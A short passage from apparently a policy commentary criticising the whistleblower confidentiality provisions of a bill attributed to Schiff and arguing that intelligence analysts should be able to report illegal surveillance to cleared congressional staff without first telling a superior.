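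The confidentiality protection in Schiff's bill has a serious flaw, because it "shall not extend to significant misconduct, including violations of law". The drafters may have meant misconduct by the person who complains, but read literally, the exception could expose someone who reports an illegal scan. The bill also lets the defence secretary, who may have approved the programme in question, decide which protections to update. An analyst who gives classified details to a reporter risks prison, so the safest route is to go to congressional staff with security clearances. Letting analysts do so without first telling a superior would impose almost no burden and would make no secrets public.
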